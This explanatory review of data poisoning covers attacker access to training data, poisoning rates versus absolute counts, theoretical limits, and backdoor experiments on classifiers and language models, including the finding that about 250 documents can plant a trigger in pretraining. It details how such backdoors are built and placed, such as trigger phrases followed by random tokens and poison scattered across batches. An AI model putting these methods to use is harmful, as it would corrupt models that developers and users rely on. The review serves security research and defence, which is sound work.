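# What data poisoning attackers can realistically control during training

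## Who can touch training data, and what poisoning it means

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples. A spam filter learns from emails that people have already sorted, and a large language model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

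Every study of poisoning assumes a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. How serious an attack is depends on these assumptions. An attack that requires controlling a tenth of the training set and choosing the labels is a serious problem if the attacker works for the company that builds the model, but nearly irrelevant if the attacker can only write a blog. This section therefore starts with who handles the data, and when.

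### One page on its way into a model

Take an invented case: a birdwatcher's blog with a photograph of a heron and, under it, the line "Grey heron at the weir".

A blogger can change a page at any time, and so can the hosting company or anyone who buys the domain name after it lapses. If the blog accepts comments, strangers can add text to it. On a site like Wikipedia, almost anyone can rewrite the main text until another editor undoes the change. These people are all outsiders, who can influence training data only by publishing or changing public content.

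Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, describe two ways to collect web pages like the blogger's for a dataset. In a distributed dataset, such as LAION-5B with its five billion captioned images, a maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user downloads the contents later. In the other approach, a curator copies the content and releases the copy, called a snapshot, as Wikipedia and the web archive Common Crawl regularly do. Once a snapshot exists, later edits to the blog don't affect it. With a distributed dataset, the blogger can keep changing the photograph that users receive until the last user has downloaded it, but the caption is fixed when the maintainer records it. Users also tend to rely on downloading software maintained by a third party, who could alter the heron photograph too.

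The source of a label depends on the kind of data. For an image-and-text dataset, software usually copies the caption from the web page. For a conventional image classifier, an employee or a paid annotator looks at the photograph and picks "heron" from a list. Annotators are insiders, meaning people with authorised access to the data, the labelling or the training process. Ordinary text for a language model has no separate label. The model learns by predicting the next piece of the text, so whoever wrote the text also supplied the correct answer.

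Data curation comes next. The developer's staff, or the team behind a public dataset, extract the text from the raw page, filter out what looks like rubbish and remove duplicates. They can drop the heron page altogether. An outsider can't set the filtering rules but can sometimes read them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that open-data projects such as Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb publish their exact sources and curation tools.

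The data that survives goes into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from the bulk of the data. Here the developer's engineers control the code, the order of the examples and the model's parameters. Afterwards they fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of material, such as example answers written by people or human judgements about which of two replies is better. The heron blog is probably not part of that material. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that an attacker might instead infiltrate the external contractors who supply much of it.

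*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) makes the same distinction: an outsider can reach pretraining through the web, while attacks on later stages assume access that ordinary web users lack. In practice the distinction is a bit less clear, because developers may deliberately gather fine-tuning data from a large number of people, as Vassilev and colleagues note. More open recruitment makes it easier for an outsider to gain that access.

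*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. 71.6% reported that their training data was not accessible, and 6.6% that it was publicly accessible. These are self-reports from companies of all kinds, few of which would resemble a developer of large language models. They also concern direct access to the finished training set. A company can restrict access to that set and still have built it from web pages that anyone could edit.

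### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

In a simple, early example of poisoning, an attacker targets a spam filter by adding training emails that are labeled as spam but contain long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking messages that people want.

Damage of that sort is hard to miss, because the filter gets worse for everyone. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first backdoor poisoning attack was BadNets, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels to a class of their choosing. In the bird example, an attacker would put a white square, the trigger, in the corner of some heron photographs and label them "pigeon". The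 resulting classifier would still recognise ordinary herons but would label a heron with a white square "pigeon". Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition, and a word or phrase can be the trigger for a language model. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor, since the testers have no reason to include the trigger.

The white-square attack is a dirty-label attack because the attacker gives the poisoned examples wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples have labels that a human checker would accept. For example, the attacker might add the square only to photos of real pigeons and keep the label "pigeon".

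A backdoor attack also requires access after training, because someone has to put the trigger into the model's input. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 6.6% of respondents had publicly accessible training data, but only 4.7% had both that and accessible inputs to the deployed model. The need for input access hardly limits attackers of a public chatbot, since any user can type the trigger phrase, but it matters more for a model that runs inside a factory.

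### Counting the poison

Researchers measure the amount of poison in two ways. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples. The poisoning rate is their share of the whole training set. For n clean examples and n_p added poisoned ones, the rate is

n_p / (n + n_p).

Suppose an attacker gets 100 poisoned examples into a training set with 9,900 clean ones, for a poisoning rate of 1%. If the developer then collects more data, so that the same 100 examples sit among 999,900 clean ones, the rate falls to 0.01%. The attacker would need 10,100 poisoned examples in total to get back to 1%.

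Whether a poisoning rate or a fixed number of poisoned examples better describes an attacker's limits depends on where the data comes from. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) use the rate in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, with industrial sensors in mind. Many such devices come from the same few suppliers and share the same weaknesses, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many with almost no extra effort. If the developer adds more sensors of the same make, the number of poisoned examples grows with the dataset. By contrast, someone who controls forty web pages still controls only forty as the web grows. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* therefore assumes an attacker who can modify a fixed number of examples.

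Poisoning rates can be hard to compare across papers for two reasons. If the attacker replaces examples instead of adding them, the training set stays the same size, so the rate is the number replaced divided by that size. For text, some researchers count tokens, the word fragments that language models process, rather than documents. A few very long poisoned pages can make up a larger share of the tokens than of the documents.

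### What the attacker can change, see and want

Grosse and colleagues split a threat model into capability, knowledge and goal. Capability is what the attacker can alter. Knowledge is what they can observe or already know, such as the training data or the model's parameters. The goal may be to make the model useless in general (an attack on availability) or to make it wrong in particular cases while it otherwise works as before (an attack on integrity). Backdoors are attacks on integrity. A third goal, breaching confidentiality, mostly concerns attacks on models already in use.

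The three are worth separating because an attacker can be strong on one and weak on another. In the regression study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, the attacker knows the training data, the model and the quantity that training minimises, but not the defence, which the researchers call a worst case. In the study by Carlini and colleagues, the attacker knows only the dataset's public list of web addresses and can change what a small number of them serve. Specialists call an attacker with full knowledge "white-box", one with little or none "black-box", and anything between "grey-box". White-box assumptions are useful for testing a defence against the worst case, but they are a poor guide to what a stranger on the internet can do.

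Open-data projects can add to an attacker's knowledge without adding to their capability. Someone who reads FineWeb's filtering code learns what kind of page gets through, which might help them write a better poisoned page, but they still can't change any page they couldn't change before. How much better the poisoned page would be is an open question that *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* leaves for later work.

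On the capability side there are five basic things an attacker could do to a training set.

| Operation | In the heron case | Can an outsider do it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add an example | Publish another page about herons | Yes, with no assurance that anyone will collect it |
| Alter an input | Swap the photograph or rewrite the text | Yes, on pages they own or can edit |
| Alter a label | Record the photograph as "pigeon" | Normally not, once a maintainer or annotator has fixed the label |
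| Delete an example | Remove the page from the dataset | Normally not, beyond taking down or blanking pages they control |
| Change the order | Make the model see the heron earlier or later | No |

Whether an attacker can control labels depends on when they act. The attacker that Carlini and colleagues describe acts after the maintainer has built the list of addresses, so they cannot change captions or labels, or add or remove addresses. Someone who publishes a photograph with a false caption before collection does control the caption, but has to guess which parts of the web the maintainer will collect. The restriction on labels mostly disappears for plain text, which has no separate label.

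*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) defines most of these operations mathematically in order to compute the worst that any permitted attack could do to a small model. In one version, the attacker may modify up to n examples, moving each input by at most ε and each label by at most ν. Setting ν to zero gives a clean-label attack, where only inputs can change, and setting ε to zero gives label flipping, where only labels can change. In the other version, the attacker may replace up to n examples with anything from an allowed range, which combines deletion and addition. In both versions, each poisoned example keeps the original's position in training, so the resulting guarantee does not cover an attacker who can reshuffle the data. This omission is harmless if the attacker is an outsider, but it is a real gap if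 the attacker is an engineer with access to the training code.

### How NIST divides training-time capabilities

The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2, lists six attacker capabilities for predictive AI, the kind of system that classifies things or estimates quantities. Four of them bear on training:

- Training data control: the attacker inserts or modifies training examples.
- Label limit: the attacker does not control the labels. This is a restriction, though it appears in the list of capabilities, and it is how NIST marks clean-label attacks.
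- Model control: the attacker changes the model's parameters, for example by sending malicious updates in federated learning, where many participants jointly train one model.
- Source code control: the attacker changes the training algorithm's code, including third-party libraries or the random number generator, which in ordinary training also decides how the examples are shuffled.

The remaining two, testing data control and query access, concern a model already in use. The list for generative AI has four entries: training data control, model control, query access and resource control. Resource control means changing documents or web pages that a model reads while it is running. The list has no separate entries for labels or source code.

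Data poisoning, as used here, falls under training data control. This category includes both an annotator who mislabels a thousand photographs and a stranger who leaves a comment under one, because NIST sorts attackers by what they change rather than how they gained the ability to do so. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires control over the training process, but they then describe three cases in which people with no special access managed it. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its release in 2016. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Someone submitted near-identical variants of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that the malware service VirusTotal would misclassify it. These attacks were possible because all three systems kept learning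 from whatever the public sent them.

A dataset scraped from billions of web pages has no such submission form. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, despite a vast research literature on poisoning. By their account, researchers start by assuming that the attacker can modify the training set, then study how much harm this does, whether the poison can stay hidden, how to defend against it and how to break the defences. Carlini and colleagues thought the absence of real attacks might have something to do with researchers having skipped the question of how poisoned data gets into the dataset.

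## What share of the data attackers were assumed to control

An attacker can usually reach only part of a training set, so anyone who studies poisoning has to assume a size for that part. Theorists took up this question two decades before the first published poisoning attacks. Leslie Valiant introduced a mathematical model of learning from examples in 1984 and a year later extended it to data that an adversary had partly corrupted. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li proved a limit on how much corruption any learner can withstand.

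### The Kearns–Li limit

In Valiant's model, a learner tries to infer a rule that divides things into two classes, such as "heron" and "other". It receives random examples of each class and must, with high probability, find a rule that misclassifies less than a chosen fraction ε of either class. Kearns and Li study the case where each example instead comes from an adversary with probability β. The adversary's only constraint is β, the share of the data it controls. It can supply anything, including photographs that would never occur naturally. It has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the learner's internal state and how often each kind of example normally turns up.

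Under these conditions, no learner can reliably keep its error below ε once β reaches

ε / (1 + ε).

For a target of ε = 5%, the limit is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8%. The theorem holds for any set of candidate rules that includes two that partly overlap, meaning that some examples fit both, some fit neither, some fit only the first, and some fit only the second. All the kinds of rule that Kearns and Li study meet this condition.

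Their proof constructs two situations that the learner can't tell apart. Suppose a bird club sorts its photographs by one of two rules. Both rules agree on ordinary herons and ducks, but rule A counts egrets and not bitterns as herons, while rule B does the reverse. If the club uses rule A, egrets make up 5% of the "heron" photographs and bitterns make up 5% of the "other" ones. If it uses rule B, the two birds swap places.

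Now the learner asks for 2,100 examples of herons, and the adversary supplies 100 of them, or 4.8%. The 2,000 honest examples contain, on average, 1,900 ordinary herons and 100 birds that depend on the rule. If rule A is true, those 100 are egrets, and the adversary adds 100 bitterns. If rule B is true, they are bitterns, and the adversary adds 100 egrets. The learner sees the same mixture either way. The adversary does the same with the "other" class. Whatever the learner decides about egrets and bitterns, it will misclassify 5% of a class under at least one of the rules, which misses the target. Collecting more photographs doesn't help, because they arrive in the same proportions. An adversary with more than 4.8% of the data can get the same result by supplying honest examples some of the time.

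The limit is so low because the errors are deliberate. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient learning algorithms can be adapted to reach arbitrarily high accuracy when labels flip at random at any fixed rate below one half. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but an adversary can choose errors that all favour the same wrong conclusion.

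The limit can be lower still if the learner is given examples of only one class. Some rules join yes-or-no features with "and", such as "has a long neck and has a grey back". Kearns and Li show that a learner given only positive examples of such a rule can tolerate a corrupted share of less than ε / (n − 1), where ε is the target error rate and n is the number of features. With 101 features and a 5% target, that is 0.05%.

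Rearranged, the formula gives the error that an attacker with a given share can force. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) writes the share as η and gives the lowest achievable error as η / (1 − η) for a predictor that always gives the same answer to the same input. A predictor that may answer at random can halve this error. In the bird club's case, the learner could flip a coin for every egret and bittern and get about half of them wrong, which would lower the error from 5% to 2.5%.

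Blanc also considers attackers who see the clean dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt. With 5% of the data corrupted and a large enough training set, the best achievable errors are roughly as follows.

| What the attacker does to 5% of the examples | Predictor with fixed answers | Predictor that may randomise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplies anything, at places in the dataset that chance decides | 5.3% | 2.6% |
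| Sees the clean dataset, then rewrites any 5% of it | 10% | 7.5% |
| Sees the clean dataset, then changes only the labels on any 5% of it | 10% | 5% |

The 7.5% in the middle row falls to 5% if the learner knows how often each kind of input naturally occurs. Choosing which examples to corrupt nearly doubles the error an attacker can force on a predictor with fixed answers. A blogger whose pages are included in a dataset with everyone else's is closer to the top row, while an employee who can edit the finished dataset is closer to the middle one.

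### Backdoors barely change the average

These limits concern average error on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the honest training data. Kearns and Li point out that a learner can ignore extremely unlikely examples because they contribute a negligible amount of error. This is reasonable if the errors are accidents, but a backdoor attacker wants the model to fail on such examples.

Suppose one heron photograph in a million happens to have a white square in the corner. A classifier that labels every such photograph "pigeon" makes one extra mistake per million heron photographs. It could meet a 5% error target, or even a 0.01% target, with the backdoor fully working.

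The attacker also has little clean data to counteract. For example, a training set might contain a million clean photographs, only one of which has a white square. If the attacker adds 100 photographs with white squares, all labeled "pigeon", the poisoning rate is 0.01%, but 99% of the photographs with white squares are poisoned. A model that generalizes sensibly from this data will associate white squares with the label "pigeon".

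Experiments with image classifiers are consistent with this. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, report that recent backdoor attacks routinely succeed on more than 99% of inputs with the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary images stays within a fraction of a percent of a clean model's. The Kearns–Li limit therefore helps in judging how much an attacker can degrade a model overall, but it doesn't give the minimum share of the data an attacker must control to plant a backdoor.

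### From one message in a hundred to three images in three million

Even for attacks on general accuracy, the limit describes the best possible learner, and real learners can do much worse. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) by attacking SpamBayes, an open-source filter that gives every word a spam score based on how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail.

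*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) classes Nelson and colleagues' main method as a dictionary attack, in which the poisoned messages contain a very large set of words, which raises the spam scores of all those words. The researchers found that adding 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000, a poisoning rate of 1%, was enough to make the filter useless.

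A simplified calculation shows why so few messages could have such a large effect. It assumes that half the training set is spam and that a word's score is its frequency in spam divided by the sum of its frequencies in spam and in legitimate mail. A fairly rare word like "hydrangea" might appear in 10 of the 5,000 legitimate messages and 1 of the 5,000 spam messages, which gives it a score of 0.09. After the attack adds 101 spam messages containing the word, it appears in 102 of 5,101, and its score rises to 0.91. The score of a common word like "meeting", which appears in 1,000 legitimate messages and 50 spam ones, rises only from 0.05 to 0.13. The attack does most of its damage through rare words, because a hundred extra messages can easily outweigh the original evidence about them.

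The 1% is also a bit misleading, because it is a share of messages rather than words. If each attack message contained 50,000 words and each honest message contained 250, the 101 attack messages would total about 5 million words and the 10,000 honest messages 2.5 million. An attacker who can send long messages has more influence than the poisoning rate suggests.

Blanc's formula gives the best possible learner with fixed answers an error of about 1% when an attacker controls 1% of the data. This assumes that some rule available to the learner sorts all unpoisoned mail correctly and that there is enough data to find it. SpamBayes did much worse because it adds up evidence word by word and never checks whether its scores still sort its training mail correctly.

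*A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) describes Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a defence that measures the effect of training examples and removes those that significantly reduce accuracy. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports that RONI completely blocked dictionary attacks on SpamBayes. It was less effective against focused attacks, in which the attacker knows something about a particular email and tries to stop the victim from receiving it. A message that makes the filter block one email has almost no effect on overall accuracy, so RONI has little to measure, and backdoors present the same difficulty.

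The rates fell much further once researchers turned to backdoors. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues tried to make a face recognition system identify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as a person the attacker chose. Their attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data and could add only a few images. About 50 images, or around 0.01% of a training set of several hundred thousand photographs, were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time.

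Carlini and Terzis assumed a smaller share in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021). They studied models like OpenAI's CLIP, which learn to match images with the captions that appear beside them on the web. They planted a backdoor by poisoning 300 of the 3 million pairs in a dataset, or 0.01%. To make the model misclassify one particular image without a trigger, they needed to poison only three pairs.

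| Study | Goal | Poisoning rate | Poison count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nelson and colleagues (2008) | Make a spam filter useless | 1% | 101 messages |
| Chen and colleagues (2017) | Plant a backdoor in face recognition | around 0.01% | about 50 images |
| Carlini and Terzis (2021) | Plant a backdoor in an image-text model | 0.01% | 300 pairs |
| Carlini and Terzis (2021) | Misclassify one chosen image | 0.0001% | 3 pairs |

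The rates fell by a factor of ten thousand, but the goals also became narrower and the datasets larger, so the drop doesn't show that a single attack became that much more efficient. A dictionary attack has to shift the scores of thousands of words, while the attack in the bottom row changes one answer. The datasets grew from about 10,000 messages to 3 million pairs. The counts vary much less than the rates, and three of the four lie between 50 and 300. This suggests that the count matters more than the rate, although four results on three kinds of model can't establish it. Researchers later tested this directly on language models and found that about 250 documents were enough.

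The lower rates make an outsider a far more plausible attacker. Someone outside the company would struggle to supply a tenth of a web-scale dataset, but Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues later found that an outsider could buy a 0.01% share. The studies in the table still assume that the attacker controls some share, as does more recent work. Wang and colleagues, for example, give the adversary "poisoning access" to a fraction ρ of a public dataset. The examples to poison are chosen at random, and the attacker then slightly alters each image and sets its label. They don't explain how anyone would get this access.

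### Published assumptions against practice

The low rates in the table were not typical of the field. Grosse and colleagues took typical rates from an earlier survey of the poisoning literature by Cinà and colleagues, which mostly covered computer vision. Of the 16 papers on poisoning in general that it analysed, 13 altered 10–30% of the training data and the other three altered more. Of the 32 backdoor papers, 20 altered 10–30% and 12 altered less than 10%.

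Grosse and colleagues then compared these assumptions with their survey of 271 practitioners. The practitioners couldn't say how much of their data an attacker could alter, so Grosse and colleagues used the share that came from public sources instead.

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that altered this share | Backdoor papers that altered this share | Practitioners with this share from public sources |
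| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 30% | 3 | none | less than 30.3% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | less than 10.7% |
| Less than 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| None | – | – | 30.3% |

The top two figures in the last column are estimates, because the questionnaire's answer options didn't match these bands. Another 20.7% of practitioners didn't answer the question. The table also includes one poisoning paper that isn't in the survey by Cinà and colleagues.

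The range that researchers studied most, 10–30%, was the least common in practice. Grosse and colleagues conclude that practitioners took either a large fraction of their data from public sources or none. This fits the two largest groups but leaves out the fifth of practitioners who took a small share.

Despite this mismatch, attacks that need 10–30% of the data could still work in practice. An attack that needs 20% would also work against a company where the attacker can alter 80%. Similarly, Grosse and colleagues note that an attack that needs 5% of the data could apply to 40.6% of their cases, since it works wherever the attacker can reach at least that much. Attacks that need a smaller share of the data therefore threaten more companies.

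The bigger problem is that the share of data from the public web is a poor substitute for the share an attacker controls. If 80% of a company's data comes from the public web, thousands of strangers supply it, and none of them controls the full 80%. The public share is therefore an upper limit for an ordinary outsider, and probably far above the real figure. But it doesn't account for people who can tamper with private data, such as suppliers or annotators, or for attacks on models that a company gets from elsewhere. Of the practitioners, 48.1% said they fine-tune third-party models, and an attacker who has already poisoned such a model needs no share of the company's own data.

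Grosse and colleagues did not use a random sample. They recruited respondents through personal contacts, social media and online communities for AI practitioners between April and July 2023. They put the margin of error at around 6%, but that calculation normally assumes a random sample. Everyone had to answer in English, and 77.1% worked for companies with headquarters in Europe or North America. About a third worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees. Few respondents had datasets the size of ImageNet, a standard academic collection of over a million labelled images. The survey is decent evidence about ordinary companies with modest datasets in 2023, but weak evidence about the few developers that train models on much of the web.

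Companies with more mature AI projects also weakly tended to use less public data (a correlation of −0.24). Grosse and colleagues expect the share of public data to decline as companies run into attacks or quality problems. Developers of large language models are an exception.

### The case for large shares

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues study regression, in which a model predicts a quantity, such as the remaining life of an aircraft engine, often from sensor readings. They argue that an attacker could realistically control a large share of the training data in industry, where many sensors share the same vulnerability.

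They add that an attacker may prefer to poison a lot of data, because extreme values are easy to notice and a developer who notices the attack can throw away the whole training set. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the average reading of 1,000 temperature sensors by half a degree. They could make 10 sensors read 50 degrees too high, which any sensible check would catch. Or they could make 500 sensors read one degree too high, a poisoning rate of 50%, which could pass for poor calibration. If compromising more sensors takes almost no extra effort, the attacker has no reason to keep the rate down.

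A high poisoning rate helps an attacker hide a gradual shift in a measured quantity, because each individual change can be smaller. This reverses the usual assumption that a stealthy attack is a small one. That assumption fits backdoors, where a low rate helps with stealth because each poisoned example contains a trigger that somebody might notice.

The argument is convincing for a fleet of identical devices, but it relies on reasoning about suppliers and vulnerabilities, not a count of compromised sensors. It also assumes the attacker can break into equipment. A 30% share may be reasonable for a factory but far too high for a web-scale dataset, where controlling one blog doesn't give an attacker control of others.

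### Defences that assume a budget

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues observe that most defences for regression assume the defender knows what fraction of the training data is poison, which they consider unrealistic. One such defence, TRIM, repeatedly looks for the subset of the training data that the model fits best and trains on that subset alone. If the defender believes that 10 of 100 examples are poison, TRIM keeps 90. If 20 are actually poison, at least 10 of them must remain in the training set. If none are, the defender has thrown away 10 good examples. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence, BayesClean, that doesn't need the fraction and instead rejects examples based on the uncertainty in a statistical model's predictions. In their experiments, it improved on earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and the number of poisoned points was significant.

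The assumption is more explicit in a certified defence, which comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can do more than a stated amount of damage. Sosnin and colleagues compute such guarantees for an attacker who can change at most n training examples. They write the attacker's choices, every step of training and the final test as one optimisation problem and give it to a solver. Any attack the solver finds proves that the worst case is at least that bad. The solver also computes an upper bound on the damage, and if an attack it finds does that much damage, the worst case is known exactly.

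Their test on a synthetic dataset called Halfmoons shows how quickly it becomes difficult to prove the exact worst case. The training set has 100 points in two classes, the model is a single linear layer, and the attacker can only flip labels. Within an hour, the solver could prove the exact worst case for up to five flipped labels. For six or more, it still produced a valid upper bound on the damage but couldn't prove that any attack would reach it. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six.

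A guarantee for five flipped labels doesn't cover six. The model may withstand the sixth or fail badly, and the defender would need a new computation to find out. A guarantee also covers only the type of change the defender allowed for, so a proof that assumes flipped labels doesn't apply if the attacker alters even one photograph. Each certificate holds for only one random seed, so retraining the same model with a different seed requires a new certificate.

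The attackers in these experiments could change very little data in absolute terms, but it was a large share of each dataset: five of 100 labels (5%) in one experiment and 50 of 320 training examples (about 16%) in another. By comparison, 0.01% of a dataset of five billion images is 500,000 images. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that exact certification is often intractable for problems much larger than theirs.

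Like the Kearns–Li limit, a certificate that limits average test error does not rule out backdoors. An attacker could stay within the budget, leave the certified accuracy intact and still plant a trigger that never appears in the test data. Sosnin and colleagues note that their method could cover backdoors if the calculation assumed an attacker who could alter test inputs as well as training data, but their experiments test only attacks that degrade accuracy or disrupt training.

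## Percentage or absolute number: how much poison a language model needs

The amount of data in a training set drawn from much of the web protects a language model only if an attack's success depends on the percentage of the data that is poisoned, rather than on the number of poisoned documents. Until 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of it.

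### One token in a thousand

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, assumed an attacker who could write 0.1% of the tokens in the pretraining data. The attacker could not choose where in the data the tokens appeared, did not know the model's design and had no influence on later training. The researchers trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each on 100 billion tokens. They then used clean data to turn every model into a chatbot, first with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two replies.

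They tried four attacks, each on its own set of models.

| Attack | Behaviour the attacker wanted | Result in the finished chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denial of service | Gibberish after a trigger | Gibberish in reply to as many as 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Context extraction | Repeating the prompt, including any private text, after a trigger | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written extraction attack |
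| Jailbreak | Answering harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent rise in unsafe answers, though the trigger often made replies incoherent |
| Belief manipulation | Favouring one product, or one false fact, with no trigger | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

Training from scratch is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues tested lower rates only with the denial-of-service attack. They tested rates as low as 0.0001% and found a clear, lasting effect at 0.001% and above.

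Poisoning 0.1% of a dataset of 260 billion tokens takes 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents at 1,680 tokens each, the average length of a poisoned document in a later study. Someone with a handful of blogs couldn't reach that rate, but Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could, because tampering with Wikipedia alone might poison up to 0.27% of the dataset they drew on.

Their experiments also can't show whether the attacker would need 155,000 documents. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. Because the percentage and the amount of poison rose and fell together, the attack's success could depend on either one.

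### The same 250 documents at every size

In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, separated the effect of the percentage of poison from that of the absolute number. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio that researchers use as a guide to using computing power efficiently, so larger models trained on proportionally more clean text. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for a total of eight combinations of model and dataset size. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

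Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Training on every combination with three random seeds produced 72 models in total. The backdoor was the denial-of-service attack from Zhang and colleagues. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and a run of random tokens.

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability that a model assigns to the average token. A perplexity of 100 means that the average token had about a 1% chance. They took 300 clean excerpts, had the model continue each one with and without the trigger, and compared the two perplexities. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was visibly degraded. They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it at any point in pretraining, whereas testing whether a model complies with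 harmful requests means little until it has been trained to refuse them.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. The last column below shows what the older assumption of a 0.1% poisoning rate would have required.

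| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The 250-document attack worked worst on the smallest model, even though the poisoning rate there was about 22 times as high as on the largest. In the graphs that Anthropic published with its own account of the study, the trigger ended up raising the smallest model's perplexity by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes. "Near-constant" therefore describes the 500-document runs better than the 250-document runs, but neither set supports the idea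 that the rate determines success.

The exact threshold is less certain than the often-quoted figure of 250 poisoned documents suggests, because no experiment used a number between 100 and 250. In the 7 and 13 billion parameter models, the backdoor began to appear after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. Using 150 might have been enough for these models, or might have produced a weaker backdoor.

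The two results roughly agree when measured in tokens. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect with a million poisoned tokens (0.001% of 100 billion) but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues found no effect with 100 poisoned documents (168,000 tokens) and a strong effect with 250 (420,000 tokens). The two teams wrote their documents differently and measured at different stages, so the agreement is only approximate.

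### Poison in one batch or in many

Gibberish is an unusual behaviour because the model stops producing sensible text, so Souly and colleagues tested a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after the trigger. To save money, they used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. They took the 6.9 billion parameter version from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it on poisoned data.

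The researchers varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5% over 300 training steps. At every rate, the attack's success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. At lower rates, the model simply trained on more clean text before reaching the same number. The backdoor was also fairly precise, as models mostly continued in English when the researchers replaced the trigger with a similar phrase.

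Souly and colleagues found that when poisoned examples made up more of each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. A model's parameters change once per batch during training, so 500 poisoned examples spread over 500 batches influence 500 updates, while 500 packed into a single batch influence only one. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, a hypothesis they left for later work.

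Concentrating the poison in a few batches can greatly increase the amount needed. In another experiment, which filled whole batches with poison, the backdoor needed about four of them to work well. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so the attack took around 4,000 poisoned examples, far more than 250. The attacker in that experiment controls the order of the data, which an outsider can't do. But a few hundred documents scattered at random through a web-scale dataset will rarely share a batch, and spreading them out this way is the most efficient arrangement for the attacker.

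The same experiment tested whether a model becomes harder to poison as it trains on more clean text. The researchers started from three points in Pythia's pretraining, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and kept the size of the updates the same. Installing the backdoor needed about four poisoned batches each time, even though the last model had trained on four times as much clean data as the first.

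### Fine-tuning shows the same pattern with different numbers

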